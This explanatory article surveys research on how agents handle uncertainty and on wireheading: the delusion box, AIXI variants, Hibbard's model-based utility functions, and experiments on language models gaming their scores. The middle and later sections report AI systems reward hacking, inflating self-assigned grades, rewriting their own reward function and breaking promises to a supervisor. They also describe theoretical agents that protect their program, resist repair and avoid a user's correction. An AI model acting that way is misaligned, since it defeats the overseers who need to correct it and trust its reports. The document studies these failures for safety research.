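Agents fell short in the more realistic tasks, where they had to estimate the probabilities themselves. In one task, the model had to judge how likely it was to answer a factual question correctly from memory, then choose between answering and looking it up at a penalty. Its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 0.62 on average. After Ding and colleagues corrected the estimates using past results, the gap fell to 0.03. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models decided whether to accept contracts for tasks they might fail. Their decisions were roughly rational given their stated chances of success, though somewhat risk-averse. This also suggests that poor decisions came mostly from inaccurate beliefs.

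But a model can also estimate probabilities well enough and still choose poorly. In *Bellman Language Models*, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) asked a language model to estimate the probabilities in a simulated coding task and gave the estimates to a standard optimisation algorithm. The algorithm decided as well with these estimates as with the true probabilities, while the model did worse when it made the decisions itself. They also studied a simulated telephone-support service, where the hidden states are faults in a customer's phone or account. Claude Opus 5.5 tended to ask about faults that never occur before asking about the most common one, though it still solved 96 percent of cases. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, often passed customers to a human while there were still checks to try, and solved 29 percent. Qwen solved 96 percent when a precomputed policy made the routine decisions.

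Agents can also gather too much information. In an example from *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), a model could pay to inspect any of 14 options before choosing one. It found the best option early, inspected all the others anyway at a total cost of 134, and finished with −40.71. After training in environments of this kind, the model stopped after eight inspections, which cost 27, chose the same option and finished with 66.29. The mistake in the first run was to keep paying for inspections that were very unlikely to change the choice. These are only two runs, picked to illustrate the point.

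Choosing what to ask is harder than choosing when to stop. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) used a version of Battleship in which players can ask questions about the hidden ships. Compared with 42 human players, many language models struggled to ask informative questions. Adding explicit calculations of expected information made their questions up to 0.227 bits more informative. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the rule from the tiger problem to conversations with users, so that the agent asks a question only if the expected gain in utility exceeds the burden on the user. Across four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, this matched or beat the best hand-tuned confidence thresholds.

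*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether recent models look for information that matters. It uses 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses, in which a simulated human operator knows facts that are missing from the agent's records. For each fact, an optimisation program calculates how much the agent could lose by not knowing it. This measure is a worst case and the value of information is an average, but both are zero if the same plan is best whatever the fact turns out to be. In one task, two vehicles have to return earlier than the records show, but only the first vehicle's new deadline changes the best plan. A limit on the length of rides in the same task makes no difference by itself but matters once the other facts are known, much like the first growl in the tiger problem.

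Tang and colleagues tested four models: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The share of first plans that were impossible to carry out rose from 5 to 28 percent when the models received every fact at the start, to 58 to 98 percent when they had to ask. GPT-6.1 Sol did best, but its average loss, on a scale from 0 for a perfect plan to 1 for an impossible one, rose from 0.03 to 0.60. The three models that asked questions regularly learned relevant facts only 5 to 12 percentage points more often than similar irrelevant ones. On most of the largest tasks, this difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task there and learned 37 percent of the relevant facts.

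In the test, the operator answered only questions about specific objects, so an agent that asked whether there was anything else it should know got nothing. Many people would answer that question helpfully, so agents may do better with them than these figures suggest. But when Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator, 43 percent of their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it.

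## The delusion box: utility computed from observations

An agent with a correct model of the world can get more reward by fooling itself if its reward depends on its observations, but not if it depends on the state of the world. For example, the plant robot that gets a reward of 1 for every "wet" reading could wrap a damp cloth around its sensor, and a better model only makes it more likely to discover this trick. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) found that what an ideally capable agent would do with such an opportunity depends on its utility function.

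### AIXI

Ring and Orseau modelled their agents on AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that can learn to act in any environment a computer could simulate. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. The agent in the tiger problem knew the rules of its world and was uncertain only about where the tiger was, whereas AIXI starts with every program that could be generating its observations. Each program takes the agent's actions as input and outputs what the agent observes. Before AIXI observes anything, a program of n bits has a weight of 2^−n, so each extra bit halves the weight.

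As its history grows, AIXI discards every program that would have produced different observations. Suppose only two programs remained for the plant robot, one of 10 bits that predicts a reading of "wet" tomorrow and one of 12 bits that predicts "dry". Their weights are 1/1024 and 1/4096, so AIXI gives "wet" a probability of 0.8. If the reading is "dry", only the longer program survives. (In reality, infinitely many programs always remain.)

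AIXI then plans ahead, averaging over the remaining programs. Write h for the history, a for an action, o for an observation and ρ for the agent's prior. Ring and Orseau's version of the calculation is

v(ha) = Σ_o ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

v(h) = w · u(h) + max_a v(ha)

where w is the weight that the agent gives to utility at that step. This is the Bellman equation again, with the whole history in place of the belief state. For AIXI, u(h) is the latest reward.

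No other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments with these weights. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out, this doesn't mean that AIXI does best in each environment. The choice of weights also matters. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes weights, called a "dogmatic prior", that make the agent almost certain that its rewards will stop forever if it departs from some arbitrary policy. The agent then never departs from that policy, so it never learns that it could have done better.

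*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) notes that AIXI and its prior are both uncomputable. Nobody can therefore build AIXI, but theorists use it to ask what an agent would do if intelligence did not limit it.

AIXI receives its reward from outside, as part of its input. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe each input as a percept containing an observation and a reward. AIXI's utility function therefore assigns the same utility to any two worlds that send AIXI the same percepts, whatever else happens in them.

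### The box and four agents

Ring and Orseau divide the environment into an inner environment and a delusion box. The inner environment produces observations, which pass through the box before they reach the agent. The box runs a program, supplied by the agent, that turns one observation into another. Each of the agent's actions therefore has two parts, an instruction to the box and an act in the inner environment. At the start, the box leaves observations unchanged. The box stands for anything that gives an agent control over its inputs, such as access to the hardware that issues its reward.

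The agent has to discover the box for itself. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to give the box's existence whatever probability their argument needs. They then compare four agents that differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight future steps:

| Agent | Utility at each step | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in the latest observation, from 0 to 1 | Sets the reward to 1 at every step |
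| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, otherwise 0 | Shows itself the shortest series of observations that counts as success |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted its latest observation correctly, otherwise 0 | Feeds itself a sequence it can predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), which rises as observations rule out more environments | Doesn't use it consistently |

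The reinforcement-learning agent adds up its rewards over a fixed number of future steps, so it only has to alter the part of each observation that contains the reward. It isn't deluded, because it can still see the world accurately and knows that its rewards no longer depend on the world.

For the goal-seeking agent, every step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose it could reach its goal in the inner environment in 10 steps, or use the delusion box to produce a convincing series of observations in 3. Reaching the goal is worth 2^−10, while using the box is worth at least P × 2^−3, where P is the probability that the box exists. The agent therefore uses the box if P exceeds 2^−7, or about 0.8 percent. This happens because the goal is defined by observations. If "the plant has flowered" is defined as "the camera has shown a flower", a picture of a flower satisfies the goal.

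The prediction-seeking agent makes mistakes while it learns to predict its environment. With AIXI's weights, it makes roughly as many mistakes as there are bits in the program that describes the environment, which is a large number for a complex world. Learning that the box exists takes fewer mistakes than learning everything else. Once the agent thinks the box more likely than not exists, it programs the box to output something like an endless row of zeros and makes no more mistakes. Unlike the reinforcement-learning agent, it cuts itself off from the world, because it has to replace all its observations.

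The box is useless to the knowledge-seeking agent for the same reason. This agent uses its observations to rule out as many possible environments as it can by some distant step. If the agent programs the box, the output is consistent with every environment that contains a box, so it rules out none of them. To learn more, the agent must let real observations through the box.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, since it is the only one of the four that behaves as designed. It doesn't cheat on its utility function, but that function is the wrong one for a designer who wants a healthy plant. A knowledge-seeking robot might dig the plant up to examine the roots, or spend its mornings recording coin tosses, since every toss about halves the weight of the programs that fit its history.

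Researchers call this behaviour wireheading, after experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. Their rats could press a bar that sent current through a wire into the reward centre of the brain. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls the delusion box a precise analogy to this for reinforcement-learning agents, which use the box to raise the reward they observe. For agents without a reward signal, the box is only a natural extension of the idea. Hibbard's remedy, covered in the next section, is to compute utility from the agent's learned model of the environment.

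A designer might instead try to penalise the agent for touching the box. Wyeth and Hutter have extended AIXI to a wide class of utility functions over histories. A history records actions as well as observations, so such a penalty is easy to define for a known box. In the real world, the penalty would have to cover every action that could corrupt the agent's inputs, including those the designer never thought of, and the agent would gain by finding an action the penalty didn't cover.

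### How sure the agent has to be

The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability that it does, and let r be the average reward the agent expects if the box exists but the agent declines to use it. Values here are average rewards per step, with a maximum of 1.

An agent that tries to use the box gets 1 at every step if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't, so trying is worth at least P.

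If the agent refuses, it gets r if there is a box and at most 1 if there isn't. Refusing is therefore worth at most rP + 1 − P.

The agent will certainly use the box once the lower bound on trying exceeds the upper bound on refusing:

P > rP + 1 − P

P(2 − r) > 1

P > 1/(2 − r)

With r = 0.8, the threshold is 1/1.2, or about 0.83. At P = 0.9, trying is worth at least 0.9 and refusing at most 0.82. The threshold is 0.5 for an agent that expects to earn nothing honestly and about 0.95 for one that already earns 0.95, because the second agent has little left to gain.

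These figures are upper limits on how probable a box must be before the agent looks for one. The calculation assumes the worst case for trying, in which an agent that looks for a box and finds none earns nothing, and the best case for refusing. If a failed attempt loses no utility, trying and refusing are equal in a world without a box, and trying is better by 1 − r in a world with one, so the agent will try if the probability of a box is above zero.

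Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, proved that manipulation is optimal for an agent that is certain it can rewrite its reward, in a POMDP whose rewards depend only on observations. They assume that a manipulating action is available in every state and always gives a reward of 1, while honest actions give at most r on average, with r below 1. An honest action now, followed by the best possible behaviour afterwards, is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). Manipulating forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), which is larger by at least 1 − r. This bound does not depend on the discount factor γ, so patient and impatient agents both manipulate. A penalty of c for each use of the box can reverse the result, because the agent then gains from manipulating only when c is less than 1 − r, which is 0.2 in the example.

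Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", and say that they give proofs where they can. The inequality for P follows from its assumptions by ordinary algebra. But they assume that the agent will explore until P is high enough, and an agent with a dogmatic prior might never go near the box. The claim about prediction relies on an approximate count of errors. The argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only an ideal version that already knows the true environment. Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly, but don't show that it does.

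### Protecting the supply

So far the agent has risked nothing by using the box. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau store the agent's program inside the environment, where other things can change it. They also define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 whenever its original program is intact and 0 otherwise.

Ring and Orseau then consider a simple case in which the only danger is that the environment may replace the reinforcement-learning agent with a "simpleton" that always sets the box to give a reward of 0. The original agent, if it knows its environment, sets the box to give a reward of 1. Its reward is therefore 1 exactly when its program is intact, which makes its utility function the same as the survival agent's. An agent built to earn rewards for useful work behaves as if its only task were to keep its program intact. They argue informally that the same should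 hold more widely, and for agents that are still learning.

Using the box is harder for the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, because they have to blind themselves to do it and then can't see danger coming. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent might first seek safety by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then turn the box on. This is a worse problem for designers than a robot that just stops working, because an agent that protects its program also has a reason to resist repair.

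### Trained systems

All of this concerns an agent defined to maximise its observed reward. Developers who train a neural network with reinforcement learning run the network, score what it does, and use the score to adjust its parameters, without writing any such definition into it. The trained system may pursue the score, or it may have learned something else that happened to score well.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that a trained agent will usually pursue something other than reward. He calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. His argument concerns policy-gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms in which reward makes the actions that led to it more likely. Suppose a human presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in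 a bin. While the robot works, its computations are about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens those computations. If the robot later discovers the button, pressing it would strengthen the tendency to press buttons, and the robot would then put away less rubbish. A robot that has learned to care about putting away rubbish therefore has a reason not to press the button.

Turner argues that although training selects for high reward, it selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies reward in training. If an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for seeking reward, the goal and red things. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but most people don't aim to do that. Turner accepts that AIXI would wirehead, but denies that real training produces anything like AIXI.

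Others think he goes too far. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Agents that plan with an explicit estimate of future reward, such as the tiger agent, are obvious candidates. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues from simplicity, since pursuing reward is a simple goal that leads to high-scoring behaviour without unnecessary reasoning in between. When a system trains on many different tasks, reward may be the only thing they have in common, a possibility Turner himself mentions. He also said that he had not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model, which is how developers now train most of their leading systems. The pretraining text includes a great deal about rewards and graders, so such a model already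 has thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* observes that the rival predictions share a justification, since a system with any of the proposed motivations would behave in ways that training favours. High scores in training therefore can't show which motivation a system has. A case where pursuing reward leads to different behaviour from the other proposed motivations would help.

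*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports an experiment with small trained agents rather than language models. The agents had a task to solve and a signal, something like hunger, that they could relieve for themselves. The total reward available from this signal was capped, and solving the task was the optimal policy at every setting checked. The agents relieved the signal and left the task unsolved. They did even worse than agents with no such signal, although a modest penalty for relieving it was enough to restore performance on the task. The agents therefore wireheaded where a perfect maximiser would have solved the task. This fits Turner's account of training, in which reward strengthens whatever behaviour the agent happens to find, better than it fits his prediction that wireheading is unlikely.

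### Language models that set their own score

Africa and Ting ran a similar test on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models had to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in a sentence. In one condition, each model graded its own answers from 0 to 1 and received that grade as its reward. In another, it still graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure of accuracy. In the control condition, it received the outside reward and did not grade itself.

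When Llama's grades of its own summaries determined its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy was about 0.05. In the control group, both were about 0.20. The gap between grade and accuracy reached 0.92, but it was already 0.55 when the grades had no effect on the reward, so much of it was ordinary overconfidence. On the film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the gap was only about 0.20. A model can also inflate its grades while still doing the task well, as Mistral did in arithmetic, where it kept an accuracy of 0.75.

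The experiment shows that reinforcement learning will find a way to control the score if the designers allow one, and that the quality of the work can fall as a result. It is much weaker evidence about the models' goals. The training algorithm makes any output more likely if it earned more than the recent average, and a grade of 1 always earned a high reward. That alone would produce a habit of giving high grades, even in a model with no concept of reward, and a model that wanted reward would have acted the same way. Africa and Ting also caution that larger models might refrain from exploiting their control over the score, or might exploit it more subtly.

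Their models only had to write down a number. Rewriting the code that calculates the reward is closer to reprogramming a delusion box, and language models have done this too, though rarely. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some models then altered their own reward function without being trained to do so. This happened in less than 1 percent of runs, and further training against gaming did not stop it entirely. The review rates the evidence as weak because the training conditions were artificial.

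Cheating within a task is far more common. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning problems and classed 57.1 percent of runs by seven leading agents as reward hacking, the general term for exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The agents often submitted results that they had recognised as invalid. But these shortcuts inflate the score through the submitted work, without changing the scoring system, so an agent that takes one might still have no interest in the reward signal itself.

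Researchers can tell a habit from a goal by changing what a model believes about its reward and checking whether its behaviour follows. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of thousands of invented documents. One set described an automatic grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the models had no example to copy.

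Højmark and colleagues then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 percent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. During training, the model's honesty had come to depend much more heavily on what it had learned about the grader.

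Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with style choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. During training, the model increasingly followed the grader when the grader disagreed with users or with the company. When users and the company disagreed with each other, its choices changed comparatively little. To check the method, they also trained models to please a particular party, and the method correctly identified that party on short programming tasks.

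This is the best evidence so far against the view that trained models don't have reward as a goal, but it is not conclusive. The tests cover a few kinds of task, mostly coding, and the o3 versions are not the model OpenAI released. The invented documents may also have had side effects. Both sets of documents made broken promises much rarer in the early version, perhaps because they discussed honesty so much.

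Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Both would do whatever the grader rewards in training. Given a delusion box, the first might set its own reward to the maximum, as Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent does. The second would use the box only if a false score helped it achieve its underlying goal.

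## Hibbard's proposal: utility computed from a learned model

Wrapping a damp cloth around the moisture sensor helps only a robot that computes its utility from the sensor's readings. If the plant robot instead computes its utility from the condition of the soil, as in the original table of four numbers, its utility averages 2.2 per morning with a working sensor. With the sensor wrapped, it could do no better than a robot with no sensor, which averages 1.6. A robot whose model includes the effect of cloths on sensors can predict this, so it leaves the sensor alone.

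Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed computing utility from a learned model as a general remedy for the delusion box. He took the idea from how he thought about his dogs. When he couldn't see or hear them, he was still confident, based on his mental model of the house, that they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. Because he cared about the dogs, he also had a reason to keep the model accurate.

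Designers who program an agent's whole model by hand commonly define utility in terms of the model's variables. Hibbard's proposal is for agents that must learn their model, so those variables don't exist yet when the designer writes the utility function.

### Learning a model, then computing utility

Let q be a program that might be generating the agent's observations, and |q| its length in bits. The program may make random choices. P(h | q) is the probability that it would produce the observations in history h in response to the agent's actions. In Hibbard's first step, the agent adopts the program with the highest score:

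λ(h) = argmax_q P(h | q) · 2^−|q|

A program scores well if it is short and makes the history likely. Suppose the plant's leaves have begun to yellow and the robot is considering two programs. One has 10 bits, includes no disease, and gives the history a probability of 0.02. The other has 12 bits, includes a root disease, and gives the history a probability of 0.1. Their scores are 0.02/1024 and 0.1/4096. The second score is 1.25 times the first, so the robot adopts the disease program.

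AIXI would keep both programs and weigh them. Hibbard's agent keeps only the more probable one, because he argues that a single program with random choices describes a random world more simply than a distribution of deterministic programs does. But if these are the only two candidates, the probability of disease is only 5/9, and the robot now treats the disease as a fact, so it has no reason to test for it. To give the agent a motive to explore, Hibbard uses a separate training utility function that makes it learn about its environment, then switches to the real one at some later step. An agent that has to keep learning can alternate between the two.

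The second step uses the program's internal states, such as the contents of its memory, as the hidden states of the world. If z is a sequence of these states and q is the adopted program, the utility of a history is

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

This is the same averaging that converted utility over states into utility over histories in the plant example, except that the states now belong to a program the agent has learned.

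The history must include actions as well as observations. A month of "wet" readings suggests wet soil if the robot left the sensor alone, but provides no evidence about the soil if the robot wrapped the sensor in a cloth.

### A target the agent never sees

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, works through two examples in detail. The first is a world of three variables, s, r and v, each of which is 0 or 1. At every step:

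- r takes the previous value of s.
- v takes the previous value of r.
- s becomes 1 if r and v were different at the previous step, and 0 if they were the same. With a probability of 1 percent, it takes the opposite value instead.

The agent sees s and v but never r. It chooses a number, 0 or 1, and gets a utility of 1 if the number equals r. It can also overwrite both of its observations with any values it likes, which is this world's delusion box. Nothing the agent does affects s, r or v themselves. Unless a 1 percent exception intervenes, they usually repeat a cycle of seven steps:

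| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s (visible) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| r (hidden) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| v (visible) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The designer can't mention r by name, because the agent has not yet learned a program that contains it. The utility function instead refers to the environment variable that the agent doesn't observe. The agent can discover that such a variable exists, because two variables have only four combinations of values, too few to track a cycle of seven. Also, if the agent overwrites its observations for a few steps and then stops, the cycle resumes at the right place, so the position in the cycle must be stored outside the observations. Hibbard used a short computer program to check that no other rules of the same minimal length produce this cycle. He argues that after enough training the agent will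 almost certainly have learned the true rules, and the designer's description will then match r.

An agent that leaves its observations alone always knows r, because r equals the value of s that it saw one step earlier. (Hibbard gives its accuracy as 99 percent, but under his equations it is perfect.) If the agent overwrites its observations for one step, it must infer the missing value of s from the previous r and v. It will be right 99 percent of the time, so the expected loss is 0.01. If it keeps overwriting, the exceptions it misses accumulate. Its guess about r is right 96 percent of the time after seven steps, 72 percent after seventy, and only half the time in the long run. Overwriting brings no offsetting gain, so the agent doesn't do it.

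The result is different if the agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its first observation is 1. It would then get this utility at only four of every seven steps while the cycle runs undisturbed, but at every step if it overwrote its observations.

### Betting on a visible target

In the second example, the agent can see the variable s but has to predict its next value. The variable keeps its value for four steps, and then a coin toss decides its value for the next four. The agent gets a utility of 1 if its prediction is right.

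Once the agent has learned the pattern, it knows when each toss is due. On three steps out of four it can be sure that the next value will equal the present one. On the fourth it has to guess. Its average utility is therefore (3 × 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it always overwrites its observations, every bet is a guess and the average is 0.5. (Hibbard's formulas compare s with the action from one step earlier. Taken literally, the agent then bets before it has seen the present value, and the average for honest observation is 0.75.)

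This agent needs to look only once after each toss. Overwriting its observations on the other three steps would not change its utility.

### When looking away costs nothing

Hibbard admits that he demonstrates his approach by examples and doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents. His general explanation is that an agent with a model-based utility function needs accurate estimates of hidden variables, so it must keep observing.

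The tiger problem supports a more general but weaker claim. If an agent's model is correct and stays fixed, the value of information is never negative, so an action that only corrupts observations can't raise expected utility. But it may leave expected utility unchanged, as in three steps out of four in the second example. In a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model can predict everything, so it has no further reason to observe. Hibbard accepts this, but replies that our universe is fundamentally random, so no agent will ever predict it perfectly.

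Randomness doesn't make every observation valuable enough to protect, though. The agent will protect an observation only if it is worth more than what the agent could gain by giving it up. One look is worth 0.01 in the first example, and the moisture sensor is worth 0.6 per morning to the plant robot. If the utility function also subtracted 0.7 per morning for the sensor's electricity, the robot would switch the sensor off and water every day. That would be sensible if its model were right, but if the model were wrong, the robot would have given up readings that might have corrected it.

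A utility function over the model's states can also assign high utility to self-deception if it refers to the wrong state. A good model of the plant's surroundings includes the soil, the sensor and the sensor's display. If the designer's description matches the display, the robot will want the cloth again. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) formalizes this with a utility function over states of the world that counts reward as the agent receives it, after any delusion has altered it. The states with the highest utility are then those in which the delusion fixes the reward at 1.

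### What the designer has to know in advance

How a designer can use Hibbard's method depends on what the designer knows about the environment. In chess, the designer knows the environment completely and can program both the model and the utility function from the start. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, a model-based utility function is impossible, because the designer has nothing to describe. The physical world falls between these cases, since the designer can't write a complete model of it but can describe things the model ought to contain. To specify a person, for example, the designer might supply a name, an address, a physical description and some photographs.

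Such a description may match nothing in the learned model, or several things at once. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps exploring until it finds a match. An inaccurate model can also do more direct harm than self-deception. Hibbard gives the example of someone whose model represents the pistol on the table as a hair dryer.

### Which model does the scoring

An agent's model changes as it learns. When the agent plans, it considers its actual history so far, h_m, and the longer histories that might follow from each plan. Its present model is λ(h_m), but if a longer history h comes about, its model by then will be λ(h). The utility formula works with either model, but the two can lead to opposite decisions.

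Suppose the plant robot can put a dry sponge over its sensor, so that the sensor reads "dry" every morning, and then delete the record of the sponge from its log. The model it later learns from the log will assign the sensor the same reliability as before. The robot will water every morning, and this later model will give "read dry, watered" a utility of 7.6. The robot's present model accounts for the sponge and predicts that the soil will be dry on 30 percent of mornings whatever the sensor reads, so it gives watering every morning a utility of 1.6.

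| Plan | Value under the present model | Value under the later model |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the sensor alone | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Fit the sponge and edit the log | 1.6 | 7.6 |

A robot that judges each plan by the model it would have after carrying it out will deceive itself, even though its utility function is about soil. In his book, Hibbard therefore gives the utility function two arguments, h_m and h. The agent learns its model from h_m and uses that model to evaluate h. Hibbard compares this to a person who turns down an addictive drug because they care now about their health and family, which they would neglect as an addict.

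An accurate log does not solve the problem for Hibbard's agent, because the agent adopts only the most probable program. Its expected belief after a test can therefore differ from its present belief. The two would always be equal for an agent that kept every candidate program and updated their probabilities exactly. In the example of the yellowing leaves, a healthy plant could have a utility of 1 and a diseased plant 0. The robot's test for the disease is always negative for a healthy plant, but it is also negative for a diseased one 75 percent of the time. Before the test, the odds favour disease by 5 to 4. A negative result changes them to 3.75 to 4, so the robot would drop the disease program and regard the plant as healthy.

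Its present model gives this a probability of 0.75. If the robot judges plans with its later model, running the poor test is therefore worth 0.75 and running no test is worth 0. A perfect test would also be worth 0, because the robot expects it to find the disease. So the robot prefers the poor test to the perfect one, although neither helps the roots. If it judges plans with its present model, all three options are worth 0 and it has no reason to seek a misleading result.

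### Replacing the utility function

Hibbard argues that, under certain assumptions, an agent that can rewrite its own code won't replace its utility function with one that is easier to satisfy. He assumes that the agent judges the future by its present utility function, foresees how a modified version of itself would act, and modifies itself only if it expects a definite improvement. A modified version's actions would be no better than the original's when judged by the present utility function, so the agent can't expect to gain from the change.

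In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out that Hibbard's result establishes only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. Another optimal policy might rewrite the agent's code when doing so is equally good. They proved the stronger result that, however the agent breaks ties, any policy it adopts will keep choosing actions that are optimal by the original utility function. Their theorem assumes that the agent knows what its modifications will do, and that neither its utility function nor its beliefs about the environment depend on those modifications. It covers only situations that the agent actually reaches.

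They illustrate this with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug, the agent can type a command that makes its utility function return 1 whatever happens. If it evaluates each future step with the utility function it will have at that step, typing the command is optimal because it guarantees the highest possible total, which is 20 with a discount factor of 0.95. If it evaluates future steps with its present utility function, it doesn't type the command, because it foresees that its later self would have no reason to win at chess. An agent that doesn't foresee the effects of modifying itself is indifferent to doing so, and may damage itself by accident.

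The theorem doesn't cover delusion boxes. Everitt and colleagues note that the chess agent might keep its utility function but alter the chess program so that it reports wins. Preventing this requires a utility function that depends on more than the reports.

### Resisting correction

An agent that judges the future by its present utility function will protect that function, and the model it is based on, even when either is wrong. Suppose the plant robot's present model represents the plant as diseased, and the robot can see that its later self might drop the disease program and stop treating the roots. Judged by the present model, this would be a disaster, so the robot has a reason to stop itself from learning. Hibbard acknowledges the problem. A utility function based on a learned model only approximates what the designers want, and it improves as the model improves. But the agent may calculate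 that the best way to satisfy the present approximation is to prevent the improvements.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal influence diagrams to analyse when agents have such motives. These diagrams represent actions, other variables and utilities as points joined by arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence a variable only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions through that variable to its utility, and even then it may not have one.

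Hibbard's proposal can be read as a way to base rewards on the agent's beliefs. Those beliefs are stored as numbers, and if the model that produces them changes, the new model may arrange the numbers differently. For example, one model might store 90 percent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first arrangement would encourage the opposite behaviour if the agent switched to the second.

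In their analysis, the agent uses its present model to evaluate the future, and its motives depend on what it assumes about its own later choices. If it foresees that a later model will guide those choices, it can affect its utility by acting now to change that later model. It may therefore try to preserve its present model. If it plans as though the present model will guide all its later choices, its planning leaves out this effect, and it has no motive either to protect the model or to tamper with it. This conclusion requires a fixed reward function and a model that affects the world only through the agent's actions.

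Everitt and colleagues illustrate the equivalent choice for reward functions with a small grid world, in which an agent should collect diamonds but starts with a reward function that mistakenly favours rocks. If it passes a user, the user corrects the mistake. It can also step on tiles that change the reward for each object. The optimal behaviour depends on how the agent plans:

| How the agent plans | What it does |
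|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Makes both objects rewarding and collects both |
| Uses its present reward function and foresees the effect of changes on its later choices | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Uses its present reward function and ignores that effect | Lets the user correct it, and collects diamonds |

Only the last agent does what the designers want, because it plans on a false assumption about its own future. Because of this assumption, it also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidental damage. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the last two designs depends on whether protecting against accidents matters more than letting the user make changes.

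Hibbard suggests dividing the work between two agents, one that only observes and learns a model and another that acts. The learning agent doesn't plan, so it can't work out that a different model would serve it better. But it needs a history that includes actions, since it has to learn their effects. Hibbard would get this history from many separate assistants, each of which talks to only one person and so never develops a model of society as a whole.

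### Good predictions, wrong utilities

An agent's model can be protected from tampering and still be inaccurate about the things its designers value. Hibbard's first step selects short programs that predict observations well, and such a program can leave out something important.

The moisture sensor in the earlier example can't tell healthy roots from rotting ones, so a program that tracks the roots predicts the same readings as one that ignores them. If tracking the roots makes the program 20 bits longer, the shorter program scores about a million times higher, and no later reading from that sensor will change the ratio. A designer's utility function about the roots would then refer to nothing in the model, however long the robot learns.

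The real world may also be too complicated for the agent to model exactly with any program it can consider. The agent must then use an approximation, and under Hibbard's rule it will choose one whose errors have little effect on predicted readings. Those errors could still have a large effect on utility, because the agent compares programs without considering utility.

According to Everitt and colleagues, a model that an agent learns by predicting observations needs to represent progress on the task only if some possible future observation would reveal that progress. They show this in another version of the grid world, where the agent can cover parts of its camera's view with fake diamonds. If it tries to add a fifth, all the fakes disappear and the view is clear again. To predict what the camera will then show, the model has to keep track of the real diamonds while the fakes are in place.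 By contrast, if the plant robot permanently glues a sponge over its only sensor, the soil no longer affects any future reading, so a model learned afterwards doesn't need to represent the soil.

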